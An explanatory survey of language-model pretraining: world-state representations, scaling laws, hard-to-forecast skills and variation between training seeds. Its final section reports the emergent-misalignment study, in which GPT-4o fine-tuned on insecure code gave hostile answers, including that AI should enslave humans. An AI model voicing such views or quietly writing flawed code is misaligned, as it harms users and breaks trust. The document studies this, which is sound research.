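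The method works for any known set of states. Researchers repeatedly fine-tune a network on small invented tasks whose answers depend only on the state. If the network has learned the states, it should give the same answer for two inputs with the same state, such as two Othello games that reach the same board through different orders of play. Across tasks, it should usually give different answers for inputs with different states. Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, even when the boards differed.

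This result is consistent with the board edits because the two experiments test different things. The edits show that a network uses the board when it predicts moves. The fine-tuning shows that when the network learns something new, it relies on which moves are legal, because that is what its training rewarded. A network can represent a variable and use it for the task it was trained on without applying it to other tasks.

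### From toy corpora to broad text

In the Othello corpus, every move depends on the state of the board, so learning that state lowers the loss on almost every token. In broad text, the location of a small town helps predict so few tokens that a model may never learn it. Othello networks therefore show that next-token prediction can produce an accurate internal state, but they don't show that it will do so for any particular subject in a general model. The poor map of New York City is consistent with this, although it improved with model size.

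The failures don't necessarily carry over to general models either. A network trained only on coordinates has had no physics textbooks in its training data, and a corpus with one biography per person lacks the repetition that helps a general model with famous people. The reversal and cipher experiments are more direct evidence about general models because they tested models trained on broad text.

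Allen-Zhu's 2025 experiments directly compare training on synthetic tasks with training on real text, though he ran them mainly to choose between network designs. On synthetic tasks, small networks learned to follow chains of several links. He also trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real text and gave them a much easier problem. The prompt listed three people's birth years, followed by statements that three other people were born in the same years as the first three. None of the models did better than guessing at the second group's birth years. Some of the differences between designs on the synthetic tasks also appeared in the models trained on real text, and early results from models with up to 8 billion weights agreed.

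Current frontier models are far larger and solve such problems easily, so this failure is specific to a particular scale of training. But it shows that a network can be able to learn a procedure from concentrated examples and still not learn it from a hundred billion tokens of ordinary text.

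## Forecasting a large model's skills from smaller ones

A large training run costs too much to repeat, so developers try to predict its result from small runs. They can predict the loss fairly well, but skills are much harder because a large model may solve problems that every smaller model in the series fails to solve, such as the birth-year problem that all of Allen-Zhu's models failed.

### The scaling law for loss

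A scaling law is a formula, fitted to finished runs, that predicts loss or performance from model size, data and computation. The usual one for loss has three terms:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, since nobody can predict every word a writer will choose. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

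For runs without repeated text, Qin and colleagues got E = 1.35, A = 205, α = 0.283, B = 16,597 and β = 0.435. For a model with 600 million weights and 12 billion tokens, the three terms are

1.35 + 0.672 + 0.685 = 2.707 nats per token

Doubling both the weights and the tokens lowers the loss to 2.41. The smaller model would need about 45 billion tokens to reach the same loss, and no amount of text could get it below 2.02, the sum of the formula's first two terms for that model. By the same formula, a model with 7 billion weights and 140 billion tokens reaches 1.92, which is below that limit. This last figure extrapolates beyond the fitted data, since Qin and colleagues' largest model had 600 million weights.

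The formula also implies that if a developer always splits computation optimally between weights and tokens, the loss above E is proportional to computation raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.17 here. Removing about a third of the loss above E therefore takes ten times the computation.

The general shape of the law has held up well, but the fitted constants have been less reliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recount how Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that the number of weights should grow much faster than the number of tokens, so early language models were trained on too little text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details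 such as which weights to count and how to tune the training settings.

These details matter most in small models, which forecasters rely on. Lourie and colleagues cite a survey that found laws based on models with 100 million weights or fewer to be unreliable, which they attribute to poor tuning. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. With only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not get a reliable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

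Larger models are easier to tune. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But even after careful tuning, small errors grow as a forecaster extends the curve to larger models. Lourie and colleagues therefore trust small runs more for learning how a design behaves as it grows than for calculating a large model's exact loss.

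### OpenAI's measurements on its own code

Companies rarely publish the losses of their best models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports the "log-perplexity" of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 on internal code kept out of training. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is the average loss in nats per token. The third column of the table converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

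| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Skill that OpenAI connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |

A modest improvement in prediction thus came with an enormous change in what the models could do. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which skills would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also proposes that AI companies agree on limits to development based partly on this measure. Such a limit would restrict how well a model predicts text, but nobody would know which skills a model beyond the limit would have.

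The figures show that pretraining has kept improving. However, OpenAI plotted the losses against dates, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute. Without that, nobody outside the company can check whether the loss fell as much as a scaling law would have predicted.

According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the release, the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. The models became far more capable during the flat period, mostly through post-training and longer reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that long reasoning greatly increases a model's skills without lowering this loss.

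Part of the flat stretch may come from the measurement. According to the commentary, OpenAI changed its token list with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this, so a newer model could have improved without its loss per token falling. The commentary also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, though the commentator doubts this.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make this comparison only because OpenAI let it use the same test code and both companies use the same token list.

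### Skills that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues drew attention to a pattern they called emergence. On some tasks, all models below a certain size score about as well as guessing, while larger ones do much better. Someone with only the small models' scores would see a flat line and predict that the large model would fail too.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can create such a jump. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

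probability that the whole answer is right = p¹⁰

| Probability for each token | Loss per token, in bits | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 gets a ten-token answer completely right about one time in a thousand, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 200 questions. Small models could improve from 0.3 to 0.5 per token with no change in score, and larger models could then improve by a similar amount and seem to acquire the skill suddenly. A score that gave partial credit for each correct token would rise steadily throughout.

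Multiple-choice tests can also hide progress. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tracked models based on Mamba, a network design quite different from the transformer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, these models never did better than guessing, but their loss on the correct answers kept falling along a smooth curve. The probability of the right answer can rise a long way before it exceeds that of the most likely wrong one.

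A score can jump while the underlying predictions improve smoothly, but that smoothness doesn't make the score easy to forecast. For a 100-token answer, a probability of 0.98 per token gives 13% of answers completely right, and 0.99 gives 37%. A forecast that is off by one percentage point per token could therefore be off by a factor of almost three for whole answers. Changing the metric doesn't help much if the user needs the whole answer to be right, as with a program that may not run if one token is wrong.

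The reply also assumes that p rises with scale, without explaining why or at what size it will reach 0.99 for a given task. The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful too. A model that has learned to add tends to get all the digits of a sum right, while one that hasn't usually gets several wrong. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) notes that changing the metric removes the jump in some cases but not in others.

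### Tasks that don't follow a simple curve

Sudden jumps are only one of the ways in which a forecast can fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024 for 46 downstream tasks. They looked for a relationship that earlier researchers had reported:

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to each task. If the formula holds, the scores form a straight line when plotted against e^(c × loss), and a forecaster can extend that line to the loss expected of a larger model. This worked for 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. The other 28 showed five kinds of irregular behaviour:

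| Pattern | Score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | Gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction, for example by rising and then falling |
| Noisy | Improves overall, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | Shows no clear change |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat for a while, then rises steeply |

The argument that sudden jumps in skill come from the choice of metric applies mainly to breakthroughs, where performance rises sharply as models grow. It can't explain why a model that predicts text better would do worse on a task. On noisy tasks, some of the scatter may come from chance differences between training runs of same-sized models.

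The 39% comes from one set of models on one set of benchmarks, so it isn't an estimate of the share of all skills that are predictable. The same task can change category from one experiment to another. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results with Magnusson and colleagues' 2025 results on ten tasks that both groups used. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in the first set of results but followed a clean curve in the second. One difference was that Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer choices. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first set but not in the second, because the second set's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it.

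A fair comparison of models trained on different corpora measures their loss on the same held-out text, but the choice of that text also affects the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two corpora, C4 and RedPajama. When the held-out text came from C4, the two groups of models had the same HellaSwag scores at the same loss. When it was computer code, the C4 models scored much better at the same loss. On CoQA, the set of conversations about documents that OpenAI had used to test GPT-2, the RedPajama models scored better at the same loss when the held-out text came from C4, and the C4 models scored better when it was code.

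This is probably because RedPajama contains more code. A model trained on it can reach a low loss on code while its English is still fairly weak, so at equal code loss it does worse on English tasks. Both comparisons used the same models and test answers, so the apparent value of each corpus changed only because the held-out text was different.

These irregularities are compatible with the near-perfect correlation between compression and average benchmark scores that Huang, Zhang and colleagues found across 31 public models in 2024. Averaging over many questions and tasks smooths out their separate patterns, so a forecaster may be right that a larger model will be better overall and still be wrong about a particular skill.

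### Equal loss on the same corpus

Forecasts become more reliable when the corpus stays the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. For each one they compared the loss on held-out general text with the loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks. A formula of this kind fitted well in most settings:

answer loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

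E₁ is the lowest loss that a model trained on that corpus could reach on the general text, and E₂ is the lowest it could reach on the answers. K and κ are fitted constants. As the model trains, both losses fall along this curve.

The researchers then changed one part of the setup at a time, trained new models and checked whether these fell on the original curve. Model size, context length and the training algorithm's settings made little or no difference. Replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba moved the curve only slightly, and a different token list usually had a minor effect. Changing the corpus moved the curve a lot. Even the Pile and its deduplicated version gave slightly different curves.

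Two models that learn from the same corpus and reach the same loss should therefore have similar skills, whatever their size or design. A developer could then predict the large model's loss from a scaling law and its answer loss from the curve. Turning that answer loss into a score is still difficult because the problems with metrics return at this step. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained mostly small models, of about 420 million weights, and supplemented them with models that others had published.

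*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger comparison on a fixed corpus. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a model with 8.9 billion weights on the same 5.73 trillion tokens as the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. Their model predicts a summary of the next group of tokens as well as the next token. Its final loss was 0.091 lower, and after pretraining it scored 2.45 points higher on average, with a gain of almost 6 points on school mathematics problems. This fits the idea that lower loss on a fixed corpus brings better skills. A more informative comparison would use the new model's scores from when it matched Olmo 3's final loss, after 51.3% of the tokens.

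Models trained on different corpora can have different skills even when their loss or amount of training computation is the same. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same design and sources of text but different proportions of each source. With equal computation, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Public models with equal average loss on benchmark text also had different scores.

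Two models with the same average loss can differ in skill, partly because the average counts every token equally. Suppose a worked solution has nine ordinary words and one number that decides the answer. A model with a loss of 1.0 on every token and a model with a loss of 0.9 on each word and 1.9 on the number both average 1.0, but the second model is more likely to get the answer wrong.

Ge and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving each token its own weight. They had a program learn the weights that best predicted the benchmark scores of existing models, then applied them to other models. The squared error of the forecasts averaged around 0.001, which corresponds to an error of about three percentage points. The method also worked for their own two series of models, which had different data mixtures. But it needs both a benchmark for the skill and models that already show some of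 it, so it can't predict a skill nobody has thought to test.

### Higher loss and better fine-tuning

Even on a fixed corpus, the model with the lowest loss may not be the best one to train further. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied a setting called weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update:

new weight = updated weight − learning rate × weight decay × old weight

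At a learning rate of 0.001, for example, the usual weight decay of 0.1 removes 0.01% of every weight at each step, so weights that the training text doesn't keep reinforcing shrink toward zero.

Han and colleagues pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including medical questions, mathematics and reading comprehension. In the clearest case, they trained models with 1 billion weights on 140 tokens per weight. The standard weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, 2.6088, compared with 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. After fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks, however, the models trained at 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better than the one trained at 0.1.

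The difference between 2.6088 and 2.7064 is large: perplexity is about 10% higher at the second loss, and a developer choosing between finished base models by their loss would reject that model. In most of the experiments, models with lower loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning, and for a model with 4 billion weights the same setting gave both the lowest loss and the best results after fine-tuning. Each group had at most ten models, so the exact strength of the relationship is uncertain, but the reversals show that a developer who relies on loss alone can pick the wrong base model.

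Han and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the better results. With more weight decay, simple probes could more easily detect the topic or mood of a text from the model's activations, which may give fine-tuning a better starting point. The models also fitted the details of their training text less closely. The experiments don't establish which of these differences caused the improvement.

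The result doesn't directly contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who tested their models without fine-tuning. A model's loss may be a good guide to what it can do now and a poorer guide to how easily it can learn something else. Liu and colleagues had similarly found in 2022 that models with nearly the same pretraining loss performed differently after further training.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

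Neither the choice of metric nor a curve fitted to loss explains why some skills need a large model. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that small models begin to learn rare tasks but lose what they have learned when training returns to common ones.

They first worked out the idea in a simple network that learns 32 tasks at once. Each task requires a number of features, which are patterns the network must pick out of its input, and the network has room for only a limited number of them. The value of a feature for lowering the overall loss is

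utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature matters to the task

The best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility. Suppose there are two tasks, one making up 95% of the examples and the other 5%, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's most important feature has a utility of 0.05, so it comes fifth. A network with room for four features uses all four on the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, though it could learn the rare task if it trained on nothing else.

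Huang and colleagues also explain how training reaches the outcome this ranking describes. An example of the rare task moves the weights towards solving it. The many examples of common tasks that follow move the same weights elsewhere, as long as the network still makes errors on them. By the time the next rare example arrives, the small network has lost most of its progress on the rare task.

A larger network has enough capacity to learn the common tasks well. As its errors on those tasks shrink, so do the weight updates they cause, just as a language model's weights barely change on text it already predicts well. What the network learned from one rare example can then last until the next. To test this, the researchers kept the total number of rare examples fixed but grouped them into bursts up to 1,280 training steps apart. Longer gaps hurt networks of every size, but small ones far more.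 Training the networks for ten times as many steps didn't help, so the small ones weren't just learning more slowly.

#### Planted tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then tested the idea in language models based on an earlier Olmo design. They trained models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma. A natural task can take so many forms that it is hard to count how often it appears in a corpus, so they added two artificial tasks that were unlikely to occur in ordinary text.

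The researchers picked 100 random tokens as symbols. In the comparison task, the symbols had a hidden order, and the model saw two of them followed by a label that depended on which came first in that order. In the other task, modular addition, the symbols stood for numbers that the model had to add. The sums started again from zero after a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs. Half appeared in training and the researchers kept the other half for the test, so memorising the training pairs wasn't enough to pass it.

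The planted examples appeared at rates from roughly 1,000 in every batch of training text to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned both tasks at much lower frequencies than small ones, and they correctly answered pairs they had not seen. On modular addition, only larger models trained with frequent examples could answer unseen pairs. They first memorised the training pairs and later, quite abruptly, began to solve new ones. A skill can therefore appear suddenly during training even when its examples arrive at a steady rate.

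Two further results support the proposed mechanism. When the researchers planted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, the models finished with a higher loss on the task, despite seeing the same total number of examples. For the units most involved in the comparison task, the researchers also compared the direction of each weight update with the direction that would most improve the task. In the model with 1 billion weights, the updates from ordinary text had a similarity close to zero (unrelated directions), with a spread of 0.02. In the model with 20 million weights, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing those units.

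Unlike most real skills, the planted tasks use random symbols that have no connection to the rest of the corpus. A rare natural task, such as translating from a little-used language, shares grammar and subject matter with common ones, so a small model may retain more of it than this experiment suggests. Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion weights or models trained for unusually long, and they present their account as one of several that may all be partly right. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* (2026) mentions another, from a team at MIT, which attributes scaling laws to the way models pack more concepts into their activations than those activations have dimensions.

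If the account is right, a small model's failure at a rare task is weak evidence about whether a larger model trained on the same text will succeed. To forecast that, one would need to know how often the task appears in the text and how much capacity the more common tasks take up. Researchers could control the task's frequency in this experiment only because they planted the examples themselves. Nobody has a reliable count of how often a natural skill appears in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

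The account also suggests that adding more examples of a task can be cheaper than training a larger model. Google's small PaLM models are consistent with this, since much of their ability to translate came from the small share of their training text that contained translations. But developers can add examples only for skills they already want, so this does little to help predict the unplanned skills that Pachocki expects to appear when loss next falls.

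## What changes when the same training run is repeated

Two models with the same size, corpus and training settings can end up with different skills, because training involves chance. Every weight starts at a random value, and the training program shuffles the text into a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so repeating the run with a new seed gives different starting weights and a different text order.

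Researchers who plot scores against model size usually train one model per size. Some use the same seed at every size to make the comparison fairer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out that this achieves little, because a small and a large network get unrelated starting weights even from the same seed.

Training runs are rarely repeated because each one takes so much computation. One run by Yamaguchi and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on 21 billion tokens and took about 1,136 GPU-hours, so 200 repeats would take about 227,000. Training the smaller of the Olmo 3 models took roughly 660 times as much computation as that run.

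### Models of one size that split into two groups

Zhao and colleagues made many repeated runs practical by training very small transformers. In one experiment, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At each size, the researchers trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seed. At many sizes, the networks did either well or badly on the longer sums, with few in between.

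As the networks got wider or deeper, the share scoring above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score within that group. The most common score jumped, because at some size most runs began to land in the high-scoring group instead of the low-scoring one. Someone who trains only one network per size will usually get close to the most common score, and so will see the jump.

There was also a real threshold in model size. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads when they varied width. But these sizes were well below those at which most runs succeeded, so with only one run per size, the researchers would have placed the threshold too high.

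On a counting task run with 250 seeds at each network size, the score rose smoothly with size for one seed and jumped suddenly for another. Over some range of sizes, the average score fell as the networks grew because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs did no worse. A drop in the share of successful runs could also explain some of the cases where larger language models seem to do worse than smaller ones.

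An all-or-nothing score can jump even when a network's predictions improve gradually, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, which changes smoothly. The addition networks still formed two groups on this measure.

The evidence from language models is less direct. The researchers took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news pages and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all copies of the smaller model scored about zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10% questions, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20% questions, all 80 scored about 25% or better.

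The larger model reached that level in every run with 10% questions, but it also made five passes over the data while the smaller one made only two, so size may not be the only reason. The skill that only some runs learned was also mostly the answer format rather than subject knowledge such as chemistry. Still, these models were trained on broad text, and their losses on the MMLU answers fell into separate groups, while the distribution of their ordinary training losses had a single smooth peak. Two runs can therefore have the same training loss but differ in a particular skill. Models with the same corpus and the same loss tend to have similar benchmark results, but this may not hold for a skill that only some runs learn.

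A larger model can still learn the wrong rule in some training runs. In a third experiment, small transformers learned from artificial English to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, so "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first and gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The example questions in training fitted both rules. On sentences where the rules give different questions, networks with three layers scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Networks with six layers were more consistent, with most of the 80 runs scoring 100% and a few scoring 0%.

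### One run of each size

Suppose that 30% of small runs and 90% of large runs learn some skill. These figures are invented. A researcher who trains one model of each size can get four results:

| Small model | Large model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% |
| Fails | Fails | 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% |

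The researcher sees a sudden jump 63% of the time, although nearly a third of small models can learn the skill. The jump is real for those two models, but it doesn't show that small models are too small to learn the skill.

This weakens many published claims that a skill emerges at a particular size, since they mostly rest on single runs. It also weakens the reply that the jumps disappear under a smoother metric, because some of them remain when performance is measured by loss. On this account, the chance of success changes with size, and a forecaster would have to predict that chance as well as how good a successful model will be.

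Estimating a training run's chance of success takes many runs when that chance is low. If one run in ten succeeds, ten runs will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If only one in a hundred succeeds, even 200 runs will all fail about 13% of the time.

### How chance enters through attention

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues traced the role of chance through training and linked it to a particular part of the network. They used the Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Each size has ten versions trained from different seeds, with up to 154 saved checkpoints per run.

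For each token, an attention head gives every available token a share of its attention, which sets how much information it takes from that token. The shares add up to one and together form the head's attention pattern. In the smallest Pythia model, for example, Rivière and Trott found a head that gave an average share of 0.76 to the word that settles an ambiguous noun's meaning, such as "marinated" before "lamb". A pattern is sparse when nearly all of the attention goes to a few tokens.

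Baherwani and colleagues counted a skill as learned if the model's top prediction for a prompt was right. One prompt listed a sequence ending in 9 and then repeated all of it except the 9. All ten models with 160 million weights learned to complete it, as did all ten with 410 million, but some of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at widely different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. On a harder prompt, where the model had to work out which of two people received something, most runs failed even at around 160 million weights.

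In a typical run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then shot up between two neighbouring checkpoints, just as some heads changed from spreading their attention evenly to picking out the useful tokens. (For most of training, neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 updates or about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so "abrupt" is relative.)

The researchers then inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the change into the one before it, and the earlier model recovered most of the difference. This is good evidence that attention was limiting the earlier model, though the 16 heads were the ones that had helped most with that same prompt. The prompts also mostly required the model to look something up in earlier text, so the result is weak evidence about arithmetic or long arguments. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether it holds for more sophisticated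 skills and larger models.

Learning was also judged one prompt at a time. The same model often learned different prompts of the same kind at different times, so it may acquire a skill gradually even when it learns each prompt suddenly.

#### Why a sparse pattern takes so long to find

The formula for the shares gives one reason. A head assigns each token a score s and converts the scores into shares:

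share of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

If the score of token j rises slightly, its share of the head's attention rises by share × (1 − share) times that amount. At the start of training, a token among 1,000 others has a share of about 0.001, so the factor is also about 0.001. Once the share reaches 0.1, the factor is 0.09, or 90 times as large. Learning is very slow at first, then speeds up as the share grows. When it speeds up depends on which way the starting weights and the early text happen to push the head.

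Heads may also depend on each other. To continue a repeated sequence, one head must record which token came before each position, and another must use that record to find what followed the current token earlier. Baherwani and colleagues found both kinds among the heads that mattered for the copying prompt.

Researchers tested the idea on artificial data with a known pattern. Each output depended on three of the 16 input bits, and was 1 if an odd number of those three were 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had to learn which three bits mattered. Finding only two of them doesn't help, because the third can always reverse the answer. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then fell sharply for one output at a time, in an order that depended on the seed. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right bits, the flat stretches disappeared.

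The study found that the hardest patterns to learn were those in which about half the bits were relevant, although its title suggests that the sparsest are the hardest. Patterns with one relevant bit were easy, as were those in which all the bits were relevant. This makes sense if learning is partly a search, since there are 16 ways to choose one bit from 16, 560 ways to choose three and 12,870 ways to choose eight. Longer inputs also made the search harder. Extra heads helped, perhaps because each one searches separately, which may partly explain why larger models succeed more often.

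### A skill that arrives on schedule

Some parts of training are more predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) studies induction heads, which complete repeated pairs. If a text has contained "Uriah Hawthorne" and "Uriah" appears again, an induction head uses the first occurrence to make "Hawthorne" more likely.

The number of updates before such heads begin to form followed a simple formula:

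updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Pythia used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula gives about 390 of its 143,000 updates. With bigger batches, the heads appear after fewer updates but more tokens.

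Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion weights, made no significant difference to the timing. Aoyama and colleagues also ran six combinations of batch size and sequence length with three seeds each, and the timing barely varied between seeds within a combination.

Much of the apparent conflict with the Pythia results, where timing varied by seed and larger models were faster, goes away when we compare results on the same skill. Baherwani and colleagues included a prompt that needs little more than an induction head, in which the model completes "atten" with "tion" after the word has appeared earlier. Even their smaller models learned this early. The long number sequence and the question about two people require more than an induction head.

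The measurements also differ. Aoyama and colleagues measured when the model's best head began to improve on random repeated tokens. A model's top prediction on a particular prompt may change much later.

Ordinary text also trains induction heads constantly, because names and phrases recur in almost every document. When Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which a repeated token was followed by the same token as before only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often tokens repeated. If a pattern improves predictions in every batch, models probably learn it at about the same point in training whatever the seed, while learning a rarely useful pattern depends more on chance. Nobody has tested this directly by varying how common a skill is and repeating each run many times, but the planted tasks that small models kept forgetting are consistent with this idea.

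### How much benchmark scores move

Random variation between seeds also affects ordinary comparisons between models. Allen-Zhu repeated training runs with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of real text. Between seeds, scores differed by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, 3 on BoolQ and 1 to 3 on similar tests. They differed by 8 and 9 points on two tests that require finding details in a document. These differences are larger than many reported improvements from new designs or data mixtures at this scale.

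Yamaguchi and colleagues reported average gains of only 1.3 points from training 3-billion-weight models on brackets first. They ran most settings once and repeated just two, with three seeds each. If their scores varied between runs as much as Allen-Zhu's did, the gains would be weak evidence that starting with brackets helps.

The best explanation for why small differences in average scores can be meaningful is that errors on different benchmarks partly cancel. Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged ten benchmarks and compared the models with and without brackets at several checkpoints on Marin's data mixture. The difference between the models varied across checkpoints with a standard deviation of 2.9 points on COPA, a small test of cause and effect, and 1.3 on LAMBADA. For the ten-benchmark average, the standard deviation was 0.5, close to the value of about 0.4 expected if all ten benchmarks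 varied independently.

Those checkpoints come from one pair of runs, which share their starting weights, so the variation between seeds could well be larger, but the cancelling should work in much the same way. The average also rose by at least 0.6 points in nine of 12 combinations of corpus and model size. A gain of 0.6 in one pair of runs would be weak evidence, but nine gains of at least that size are harder to attribute to luck.

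Batch size is a less convincing explanation. Larger batches make each update less noisy, and Yamaguchi and colleagues used 2.1 million tokens per batch partly for this reason. But Pythia's batches were just as large, and its models still learned different skills depending on the seed. Allen-Zhu found similar differences when he kept the order of the data fixed and changed only the starting weights, so noise from the choice of text in each batch can't be the only cause.

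Model size might matter, since larger models learn many skills more reliably. For a skill that a run either learns or doesn't, with probability p, the standard deviation between runs is

√(p × (1 − p))

The standard deviation between runs is 0.50 when half of them succeed, 0.30 when 90% do and 0.10 when 99% do. So increasing model size reduces variation in skills that most runs already learn. It also allows some runs to learn harder skills that none learned before, so scores on a benchmark of those skills would vary more. The two sets of runs can't isolate the effect of size, because they also differed in corpus, length of training and choice of tests.

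### The largest models

None of these experiments repeats a full pretraining run with more than 3 billion weights. The experiments with hundreds of seeds per model size used toy networks, and the one on Qwen2.5, which used 80 seeds, reset only part of a finished model. Outsiders therefore see the result of only one training run for a frontier model and have no measure of how much the results would vary if it were repeated.

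Models have improved from one generation to the next across many skills and at several companies, which is too broad a pattern to be luck. The date when a particular skill first appeared is much more likely to depend on luck. If a model lacks a skill, its developer can't tell from that one run whether the model was too small, the corpus had too few examples, or a different random seed would have worked.

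## What narrow fine-tuning brings out of a broadly trained model

A model can also have tendencies that ordinary tests miss and that appear only after further training. If a developer fine-tunes a model on answers about one subject, its answers on unrelated subjects may change too. The new examples don't cover those subjects, so they can't have taught the model what to write about them. Whatever connects the subjects must already have been in the model. Fine-tuning experiments are therefore evidence about earlier training, though most start from models already trained as assistants and can't fully separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

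### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025, and *Nature* published it in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 machine-written coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. In one task, a user wants to finish a program that receives patients' insurance details. The code in the answer reads those details with a Python function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data, and the answer includes no warning about the danger.

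According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions that had nothing to do with code, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. (The name has nothing to do with skills that emerge as models grow.)

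In the most informative control, the training answers contained the same kind of insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. An assistant that gives flawed code to someone preparing a lesson on computer security is helping them. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the hostile answers, and it mattered whether the user had asked for it.

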